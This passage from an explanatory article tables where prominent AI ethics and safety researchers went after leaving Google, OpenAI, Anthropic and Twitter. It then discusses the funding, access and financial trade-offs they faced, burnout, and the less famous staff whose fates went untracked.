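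### What happened to the people who left

Most of the well-known people found other work in the field.

| Person | Left | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google, 2020 | Founded DAIR, an independent research institute |
| Margaret Mitchell | Google, 2021 | Ethics research at Hugging Face |
| Samy Bengio | Google, 2021 | AI research at Apple |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Twitter, 2022 | Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems |
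| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Alignment research at Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Planned to study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Said he was leaving the AI industry |

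Those who went to nonprofits gained the freedom to publish but lost most of the money and access that a large company provides. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in December 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations, about what Alphabet spent on research and development every hour that year. Google's lawyers can no longer ask Gebru to soften a paper, but she also can't inspect Google's models or talk informally with the engineers who work on Gmail's suggested replies. Leike joined another frontier AI company, so he still has access to such a company's models and computing power, but he also still depends on executives' decisions.

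The financial losses varied widely. Coxon gave up unvested stock, as anyone leaving a job would. Kokotajlo had risked equity he had already earned. Sutskever was soon running a company that investors valued at $5 billion.

MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 on burnout among people who work on responsible AI. Mitchell, one of them, had regular breakdowns at Google and took medical leave well before the company fired her. This suggests that the job itself can do the damage and that leaving may sometimes be a relief. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed lost their place in a mission that, Korbak and colleagues wrote, had been central to their lives.

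The table lists people whose names reporters knew, and a famous researcher can find a new employer in a week. The seven people who joined Microsoft's video call in March 2023 and the ethics staff at Twitch lacked that advantage, and no one seems to have tracked what happened to them. Ethicists from closed teams were also looking for work while several of the largest employers of ethicists were cutting those jobs.
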